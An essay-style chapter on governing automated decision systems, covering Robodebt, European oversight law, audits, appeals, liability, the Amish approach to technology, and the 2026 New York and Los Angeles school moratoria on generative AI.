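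De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did well because they heard the call themselves, could look up the family's history in the county's records, and had learned the job before the score existed. The facts that the software had read as zero were still correct in those records. The Robodebt staff also had relevant evidence, but their managers forbade them to use it. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these conditions mattered, and they ask whether people hired after the score arrived would do as well. A county that wants to keep this safeguard should find out before the staff who learned the job without the score retire.

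### What European law requires

One of the European Union's two main rules on human oversight of automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an automated decision is made under a contract or by consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result.

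The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word seemed to leave a large gap. One company could produce a score, another could follow it, and each could say the other had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

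Under the ruling, Article 22 probably wouldn't have applied to the invented benefits office in its first year, when officers treated the score as one piece of evidence. Once they confirmed every score, the supplier might legally have been making automated decisions, whatever the office's written policy said. The court didn't say how strongly an office must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, so an office that overrode one score in twenty could still dispute whether it did.

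The second rule, Article 14 of the AI Act, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also says that they should be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest aim, because people who know about the bias can still follow a machine that is wrong. Article 26 requires more of the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could read "support" as including 45 minutes per file, but an office will be tempted to offer a course instead, as it could for the AI literacy duty.

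These requirements don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits, credit and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Companies had complained, fairly, that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. Until December 2027, someone with a complaint about an automated benefits decision has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

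Australia has also moved slowly, given the harm Robodebt did. Its government accepted all the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. Guidance for officials who draft laws now says that a system making decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026). But in September 2026 The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that an independent member of parliament had introduced a bill to enact the main safeguards because the government hadn't committed to doing so. Ed Santow, the former human rights commissioner, warned in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that a separate bill on disability support would let a minister automate decisions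 that normally call for human evaluation.

### Proof before use

Green proposes that governments stop relying on the person using an algorithm for oversight and scrutinize the institution more. Before using one, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, show that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it, and get public approval.

Testing a system first needn't be expensive. If 60 per cent of a scheme's debts are wrong, the chance that five chosen at random are all correct is about 1 per cent. At 45 minutes a file, one officer could expose a system that bad in half a day. Showing that a system is good takes longer. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random files is

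(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of files contain a mistake, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 59 is just under 5 per cent. So an agency that checks 59 files, which takes about six days, and finds no mistakes can be reasonably confident that fewer than one in twenty is wrong. The agency has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the software, and a clean result on typical files shows little about rare groups, such as people who move house often.

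Robodebt shows that tests alone are not enough, because the agency ran a pilot, got an alarming result and went ahead. A test protects people only if somebody outside the agency sees the result and a bad result stops the system from being used. Setting the pass mark in advance also helps, since officials who have promised savings are likely to find reasons to accept a bad result afterwards.

### Reasons and appeals

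People who are given reasons for a decision can see what to dispute, and if they can also appeal, someone else can correct it. European law on reasons has become fairly demanding. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian who had been refused a mobile-phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company that ran the check had to explain in plain terms how it had actually used that person's data, and a formula alone would not be enough.

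Appeals correct only the cases that people bring. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 people with wrong debts, 100 of them appeal, and 80 win. The agency cancels those 80 debts and collects the other 920. Those who don't appeal are likely to include people who are ill, can't read the letter or assume the government must be right.

A successful appeal can do more good if it affects similar cases. Members of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases from 2017, but the agency didn't challenge the rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal didn't normally publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing about them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level decisions. It also recommended a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how any automated process works,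 and access for independent experts to the rules behind it. An agency could go further and automatically suspend a type of decision when, say, a third of the appeals against it succeed.

Appeals also help little if the rule itself is cruel. Dutch parents could go to court, and for years judges told them the tax authority had applied the law correctly.

Who has to prove what can matter more than whether there is an appeal. A claimant with missing payslips may be unable to disprove a debt, but wouldn't need to if the agency had to prove it. The Dutch government went to the other extreme when it compensated its victims. Officials assumed that the records of letters were incomplete and believed parents who said they hadn't received one. NL Times (2026) reported newspaper findings that about 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly, and the ministry replied that it couldn't tell without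 reassessing every file. If those payments were a mistake, it was an expensive one, but still better than bankrupting a family over a form.

### Audits and planted errors

An independent auditor can look for errors in the cases of people who never complained. The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easy they are for people to deal with.

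The Ombudsman's failed investigation shows that such a body needs the power to draw 59 files at random and ring the claimants. If it has to ask the agency for documents, it depends on the agency's honesty. The Royal Commission also proposed a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman and stronger powers to obtain information. The anti-corruption commission says that the government has since carried out the recommendations in this area.

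Audit rules tend to work poorly when they leave too much to the organisation being audited. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The next year, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking it. An audit can also measure the wrong thing, as with the accuracy check that couldn't distinguish a lender that caused defaults from one that prevented them.

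The fault in Allegheny County served as an accidental audit of the staff, because it showed them wrong scores and left a record of what they did. An office could run such an audit on purpose by mixing altered old claims, like those suggested earlier for testing a course, with real ones. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, sometimes showing them the image of a weapon that isn't in the bag.

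Planting errors may also keep people alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained a target, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. An officer whose software is nearly always right faces the same difficulty, and planted errors make mistakes less rare. It is less certain that this would work for benefits files, because finding a wrong fraud score can take 45 minutes, far longer than the glance needed to spot a knife in an image.

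An office should use the results to assess its human check as a whole before it assesses individual officers. If one officer catches 3 of 12 planted errors, that officer's true detection rate could be from about 6 to 57 per cent. If ten officers together catch 30 of 120, the overall rate is probably between 18 and 34 per cent, which is enough to show that the check misses most errors. The office should include correct scores in the test as well, or it will reward officers who reject everything.

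### Making the institution pay

Liability gives an institution a reason to use the other safeguards while leaving it free to choose among them. It should fall on the body that chose to use the system, since that body sets the workload and can drop the software. Air Canada tried to avoid liability after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about discounted fares, suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

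Small individual claims seldom deter anyone. Suppose an agency wrongly collects $2,000 from each of 1,000 people, and a tenth of them sue and get their money back. The agency keeps $1.8 million. It would gain nothing only if each successful claimant received $20,000, or if one case won refunds for all 1,000 people.

Class actions, in which many people sue together, bring the second solution closer. In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt claimants, an average of $3,800 each, and SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. A finance minister who expected that bill in 2015 would surely have asked more questions. But the final settlement came more than ten years after the scheme began, and taxpayers paid it, so the risk of a similar lawsuit would do little to deter a manager whose promotion depends on this year's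 savings.

This is a good argument for promptly charging the cost of errors to the budget of the department that makes them. For instance, an agency could have to pay each wrongly accused claimant a fixed sum within a month of cancelling the debt. Managers would then have a monthly cost to worry about, but they might also be tempted to admit fewer mistakes, so someone else would have to decide which debts were wrong.

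### Being able to stop

An institution that finds a serious fault can switch the system off only if its staff can do the work without it. The easiest way to preserve that ability is probably to have staff keep using it. If an office handles 1,000 files a month and sends 50 of them, chosen at random, to officers who can't see the system's score, the extra work at 45 minutes a file comes to 37.5 hours a month, or one officer's week. Those files also provide a comparison group, which would show whether the scores improve decisions. No large trial has tested whether 50 files a month is enough to maintain the skill. Aviation regulators take the general idea seriously, and in 2013 the US regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

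An institution can approve a system for a limited time, say two years, after which the approval lapses unless somebody with authority renews it on fresh evidence. Without an expiry date, a system can gather what Hughes called momentum because nobody gets round to stopping it. If Robodebt's approval had lasted two years, ministers would have had to defend it in 2017, when newspapers carried criticism of it almost daily.

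Renewal can become a formality, especially if the evidence comes from the agency that wants to keep the system. The US Congress put expiry dates on some of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001, then extended them repeatedly before several lapsed in 2020. Renewal is almost certain to become a formality if the office has no other way of working. The benefits office in the invented example paid when its supplier doubled the price because it had no alternative, and it would have renewed the permission for the same reason.

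## What "AI wisdom" would consist of

AI wisdom is a society's collective prudence about when, how and whether to use AI. Audits, appeals and expiry dates help an institution control a system it has adopted, but somebody has to decide whether to adopt it. Prudence here means good judgement about what to do, which sometimes calls for boldness, so a society that refused every new system wouldn't be prudent.

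### Cleverness, literacy and checklists

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. A skilled burglar is clever, but a person with practical wisdom also chooses good goals. What AI researchers call intelligence is usually closer to cleverness. A society could have plenty of cleverness and still build an excellent fraud-scoring system for an office that needed simpler forms instead.

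AI literacy is a skill individuals have. Even if everyone in the invented town had understood the scoring software perfectly, the benefits office would still have drifted into relying on it, because nobody consulted the residents.

Ethics checklists work well against mistakes people have made before, but are poor at revealing questions they omit. Nowotny writes in a heading of her book that ethics "is more than a checklist". Amsterdam's Smart Check would have passed most checklists, but its critics thought the city shouldn't have built it at all.

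### Machines that might be wise

Some researchers want to make AI systems themselves wise, a goal known as artificial wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as the ability to handle problems that calculation can't settle because nobody can learn the probabilities or compare the values at stake.

Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. "Trust your judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both good rules for a doctor, but here they conflict. To choose between them, Daphne needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct her own thinking. In their account, metacognition has three functions: finding the information needed to apply a rule, choosing between rules that conflict, and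 checking that the result isn't absurd.

They argued that the AI systems of 2024 were weak at metacognition. For example, the systems were overconfident and sometimes claimed abilities they didn't have. Better metacognition could reduce over-reliance. If the fraud software marked claims unlike any it had been trained on, the officer would know which files to open first.

Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues argue in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?* that wisdom requires a body, experience of life and "resonance", a mutual and meaningful relationship with the world. They conclude that AI lacks these and that people should cultivate their own wisdom instead. Their survey, which 144 people completed, asked about participants' own experiences of resonance, so it can't show what a machine can do. Their conclusion follows mostly from how they define wisdom. A town looking for an adviser would care more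 about the quality of the advice than about whether the adviser met that definition, so the definition by Johnson and colleagues is more useful here.

Even a wise machine wouldn't make a society wise about AI, because people would still have to decide what to consult it about and how to check whether it was as wise as its maker claimed.

### From Aristotle to Pentland

Aristotle observed that people deliberate only about things they can change. Someone who believes that AI's course is fixed can respond to it cleverly, for example by buying the right shares, but can't be prudent about it, because prudence requires deliberation.

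In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and the near future because people's actions reached little further. Modern technology affects people who aren't born yet, so its users have duties to them. Because nobody can reliably foresee these effects, Jonas wanted people to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones when humanity's survival is at stake. This rule gives no guidance when both options have gloomy forecasts, such as when one side fears AI and the other fears a pandemic that AI might have prevented.

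Shannon Vallor, who warned about moral deskilling, argued in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) that technology changes too unpredictably for fixed rules, so people need traits that will serve them in any circumstances. Vallor lists twelve, including humility, courage and care, drawing on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics. On this view, wisdom is something people have to practise. But good character may achieve little in a bad institution, as happened with the Robodebt staff who saw the errors.

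In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats humanity as a single agent that can be prudent or reckless. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humanity is about 200,000 years old. On the scale of an 80-year life, that makes it 16, old enough to get into serious trouble. Ord also points out that humanity can't learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that ends it. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because humanity has no single mind that can resolve to be more careful, as a 16-year-old can.

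Nowotny came up with the phrase "future needs wisdom" on a flight home from an AI conference, as the ending of a haiku she wrote because she was dissatisfied with the one an AI had written for her discussion group. openDemocracy's *The “future needs wisdom”* explains what she means by it. Policy involves trade-offs between aims that often can't be compared, while a machine-learning system maximises "a single quantity" and doesn't tolerate ambiguity. She also recommends "cathedral thinking", named after the builders who knew they wouldn't live to see their work finished. A designer could reply that a system can report several quantities and leave the trade-off to people, which is a good reply if people then make the trade-off.

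In *AI's missing ingredient*, an excerpt from the 2025 book *Shared Wisdom*, Pentland emphasises what communities know. In the 1980s, banks began to replace neighbourhood credit managers with automated systems. Lending became more uniform, but the banks lost the managers' knowledge of local people, and more than half of community financial institutions disappeared over the following decades. Pentland concludes that AI should support human deliberation, not replace it. This history is rather too simple, because deregulation and mergers also closed many small banks. Pentland similarly links the Soviet Union's collapse to a mathematical planning system, although Soviet planners used only parts of it.

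### Can a society be prudent at all?

Perhaps a society is prudent when its members are. Aristotle compared a crowd's judgement to a feast to which many people bring dishes, and in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is only 40 per cent, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. If all 101 ask the same chatbot and believe it, the majority will be right as often as the chatbot is.

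A society of prudent people can also be imprudent. Each depositor who joins a bank run may be acting sensibly, but together they ruin the bank.

Airline crews make mistakes all the time, yet flying has become very safe, partly because crews can report many of their errors without punishment and investigators publish what they find. This suggests that a group's prudence depends mostly on its procedures. Those procedures still need enough honest people to operate them. In Australia, Robodebt went ahead because officials ignored a pilot study and legal advice and misled the Ombudsman.

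### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for any such procedure. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. But public-health experts had warned about the lead by 1925, so ignorance explains only part of the delay. As with Robodebt, the people who could have acted often had the information.

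Collingridge thought it more realistic to keep decisions easy to correct than to forecast better. An invented city with 100 schools shows why. An AI tool has an even chance of helping or harming pupils. Each year it adds one point of benefit per school if it helps and subtracts one if it harms, and a year's use shows which. Removing it from every school would cost *R* points. These are the totals over ten years, if the city keeps a helpful tool and drops a harmful one:

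| | If the tool helps | If it harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schools at once | 1,000 | −100 − *R* | 450 − *R*/2 |
| Ten schools first | 910 | −10 − *R*/10 | 450 − *R*/20 |
| Nothing for a year, then ten schools | 810 | −10 − *R*/10 | 400 − *R*/20 |

If removal is free, trying the tool in ten schools is no better on average than adopting it everywhere. The case for the small trial gets stronger as the cost of removal, *R*, rises. But if the tool has an 80 per cent chance of helping, adopting it everywhere is still better as long as *R* is below 300.

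The example assumes that ten schools reveal as much as a hundred and that harm shows within a year. Some harms, such as the slow loss of a skill, take longer to appear.

### Five requirements

To judge a choice well, people have to notice it and know what they want from it. To act on their judgement they must be able to refuse, and to correct it they have to find their mistakes. The people who live with a system also know things about it that its buyers don't. This gives five requirements, each of which an outsider could check:

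1. People notice that they are making a choice. The institution can name the date on which somebody with the power to say no considered doing so.
2. They know the aim. Before adopting the system, they wrote down what it was for and what result would count as failure.
3. They can refuse the system and reverse the decision. They know what leaving would cost, and they have recently done some of the work without it.
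4. They learn from error. Somebody looks for mistakes, and the institution can point to something it changed because of them.
5. They include the people affected, who get a hearing while the decision is still open.

The benefits office failed the first requirement and eventually the third. Robodebt failed the fourth, because the alarming results of its pilot study changed nothing. A society could meet all five requirements and still choose badly, through bad luck or bad values, or meet none and get lucky. But over many decisions, a society that meets them should do better.

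### What procedures have achieved

The United States Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technology. In 1983 the office reported that there was little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. This is a close precedent for AI, because employers had been using a machine to judge people's honesty. But the report was only one influence on the law, and the office could only advise. Congress abolished it in 1995 to save money.

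Denmark gave ordinary people a bigger part. From 1987 its Board of Technology held consensus conferences, in which a small panel of lay people studied a technology, questioned experts in public and wrote a report. After a 1989 conference on irradiated food, parliament decided to allow irradiation only for dried spices. In 2011 the government decided to end the board's public funding. Both bodies depended on the politicians they advised, which is a problem for an institution that may have to give them unwelcome advice.

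Citizens' assemblies are larger, and their members are usually chosen by lot, which stops campaigners from filling the seats. In 2019 France convened 150 people to propose climate policies, and President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government then weakened or dropped many of the 149 proposals, and the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A government can reasonably reject an assembly's advice, but it shouldn't promise in advance to accept it.

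Medicine adopts new drugs in stages. Researchers test a drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then often on thousands. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Developers had hopes for every one of those drugs, so a maker's confidence is weak evidence that a product works. AI is harder to test in stages, because a company can change its model a month after the trial ends.

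Moratoria have worked when they were short and people used the time. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on safety rules, and the work resumed. Few people outside science took part, so in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to investigate. After questioning scientists for months, the panel recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the pause evidently didn't drive the science away.

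By contrast, an open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months, but no major laboratory did. The people who wrote it had no power over the laboratories, which were competing with one another, whereas the Cambridge council governed the land the universities stood on.

### Telephones at the end of the lane

The Amish have examined new technology one device at a time for more than a century. Each church district consists of a few dozen families, and its baptised men and women usually affirm its rules twice a year before communion. In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly describes how someone who wants a new device may get the bishop's permission to try it while the neighbours watch how it affects the family and the community.

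Around 1910, Amish leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from homes, partly because they encouraged gossip. Shared telephones came later, often in small sheds where they couldn't interrupt dinner. Many districts let members ride in cars but not own them, because a car in every yard would scatter the community. These rules make more sense as judgments about what a device would do to the community than as objections to machines, the assumption that makes them look arbitrary to some outsiders.

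This practice meets the first four requirements better than almost any modern institution does. The Amish population has also doubled roughly every twenty years, so the rules haven't driven most young people away, although leaving can mean losing one's family. Whether the practice meets the fifth requirement is more doubtful, because women can't be ministers and a member who breaks the rules may face shunning.

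A city can't copy all of this. The Amish know their aim because they share a faith, and their districts are small enough for everyone to see the results of a trial. But a city could permit devices provisionally and routinely ask how each one affects other people as well as its owner.

### Two school districts say no

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States barred most of their students from using generative AI at school. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium for students up to eighth grade (about age 13). It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's students. Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in five pilots, and there are exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*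 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that later that day Los Angeles barred all of its students, an estimated 378,000, from using generative AI on district devices for one year.

Both districts recognised that they had a choice. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the technology industry wanted people to believe that AI in early education was "not only inevitable, but necessary", and he disagreed. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) summarises Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling's argument that the appearance of determinism is convenient for those who hold power over technology. Determinism could be convenient for them and still be true, but the two districts showed that schools could refuse. It is less certain that they will keep refusing. Mills Rodrigo recalls that both banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release in 2022 and were moving towards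 permitting it by the following summer.

New York also said its aim is for children to think, read and work through difficulty with teachers and classmates. But the policy in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* doesn't specify what result would lead the city to extend or lift the moratorium. A coalition of parents and teachers welcomed the decision but complained that the city had no metrics for evaluating AI tools.

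A dispute with Google soon tested the districts' ability to refuse. According to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*, the company announced in November that, starting in January, schools could have its search engine with AI features or not at all. Los Angeles had reportedly been using another company's software to block AI summaries in search results. Kelly Gonez, a member of its school board, called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). "Hostage" is a little strong, since other search engines exist, but many California schools also rely on Google for laptops and email, and a district that depends on one supplier for so much will find it harder to refuse the next change.

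Both decisions are weakest in how much the city will learn from them. New York's pilots are all in high schools, while the moratorium covers younger children, so by next summer the city may know something about 15-year-olds who practise writing with an AI tool for 15 minutes a week, but hardly anything new about nine-year-olds. Because high schools apply to join the pilots, enthusiastic schools will probably be over-represented. The city also describes its evaluation plan as "limited". If more classes apply than it can take, it could choose among them by lottery and compare those that got places with those that didn't, at almost no extra cost.

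Los Angeles is conducting a review instead of running pilots. A committee will recommend a policy by the end of the school year, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive. The committee will have to rely mostly on evidence from elsewhere, and there are few strong studies, mostly of university students. One district can reasonably wait for others to run trials, but if every district waits, there will be no trials to learn from.

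The objection that a trial would use children as test subjects also applies to adopting a tool without one, because the school is still experimenting but keeps no records. A state legislator who supported New York's decision praised it for "not experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology".

The districts differed most in how they included people. New York published a draft in March that left most decisions to teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark". Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that more than half of the City Council signed a letter asking for a halt to expanded AI use. The city has promised that a panel including students, parents and teachers will report in April 2027.

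On 1 September, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) told Los Angeles residents how they could help decide that question. The next day, at the first meeting of the committee set up to discuss it, they learned that officials had already imposed a ban. Parents who had come to demand one rewrote their speeches on the spot to say thank you. In November the district again surprised parents and students by blocking Google's AI features without a formal announcement (PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026)). The parents liked the ban, but officials could have lifted a ban in the same way.

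A one-year pause on AI is defensible in both cities, even on such thin evidence. In the invented city, a year with no trial meant a modest loss of 50 points out of about 400. The real loss may be smaller, because a district can easily lift a ban and no reliable evidence shows that young children are missing much. Children who never learn to work through a hard problem could lose far more. For high schools, New York's decision is close to prudent, since the city is trying the tools on a small scale. For younger children, both bans are only cautious so far, because neither city has a plan to learn what it would need to know before ending them.

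Some campaigners want much longer bans. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year ban, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), and Fairplay's *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026) repeats the group's call for five years. The best argument for a long ban is that some harms take years to appear, but a ban of any length doesn't reveal them on its own.

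School bans on AI may not even prevent students from using it. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that students can still use chatbots on their own devices at home. The bans are therefore uneven, since a child with only a school laptop can't get an essay written in the evening as a child with a phone can. Home use will also make it harder to compare districts with and without bans.

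Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor, supports restrictions but would rather let schools or communities set them than impose one rule on a huge district (Education Week, 2026). Researchers could also learn from comparing schools with different rules.

### Vague, and whose?

Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar at a Benedictine school of theology, reviewed Nowotny's book and called its plea for wisdom reasonable, even vital, but vague about how to achieve it. Herzfeld asked how an AI program could embrace ambiguity and still be useful, and whose cultural heritage it should embody.

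The five requirements partly address this complaint, since anyone can check whether a school district has written down what would count as failure. But an institution could meet them on paper by defining failure so narrowly that nothing qualifies. The requirements also can't determine how many honest families the benefits office should investigate to catch one fraud. Some vagueness is unavoidable because such questions require wisdom and no formula can settle them.

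Whose wisdom should count is a harder question. Psychologists' theories of wisdom overlap a good deal, and those that Johnson and colleagues compare mostly include some form of humility and attention to other people's views. Two parents with both qualities can still disagree about chatbots in schools. Education experts and students in Los Angeles had mixed reactions to the ban, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026). A fair procedure can settle who decides, and give the losers a reason to accept the result, without showing that the winners were right. It also favours people who can take part. Children can't vote for the school board, and the future generations Jonas worried about can't take part at all.

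### The victims of caution

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations and burned more coal as a result. In 2019 Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. These deaths are much less visible than those from a nuclear accident would be. A society that counts only the harm done by the technologies it adopts will be too cautious without realizing it.

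The same could happen with AI. If a hospital rejects an accurate diagnostic system, some patients the system would have saved will die, and their families will never know. A prudent institution would estimate the harm of waiting as carefully as the harm of going ahead, and would make exceptions where waiting hurts most, as New York did for students with disabilities. Jonas's advice to weigh gloomy forecasts more heavily suits threats to humanity's survival, but it would have kept many useful medicines off the market if applied to every decision.

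Competition can also put cautious actors at a disadvantage, as in the prisoner's dilemma AI companies face. But many institutions don't face that kind of competition. For example, a city risks very little by keeping chatbots out of 12-year-olds' classes for a year.

### Could AI make societies wiser?

AI might also improve collective judgement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. After each person wrote an opinion, the AI drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it using the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

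A preference of 56 per cent is small, but an AI mediator can work with thousands of people at once. New York received far more opinions on its draft policy than one panel could discuss. If software could summarise them fairly, officials might learn what most parents want, not only the best-organised ones.

However, a group can agree and still be wrong. Condorcet's result also depends on people judging independently, and they no longer do so if one system frames the question for everybody. A slight slant in its summaries could shift opinion across a whole city without any resident noticing. A city could check for this by having two unrelated systems and a few people summarise the same comments, and by inserting a distorted summary into some discussions to see whether anyone objects.
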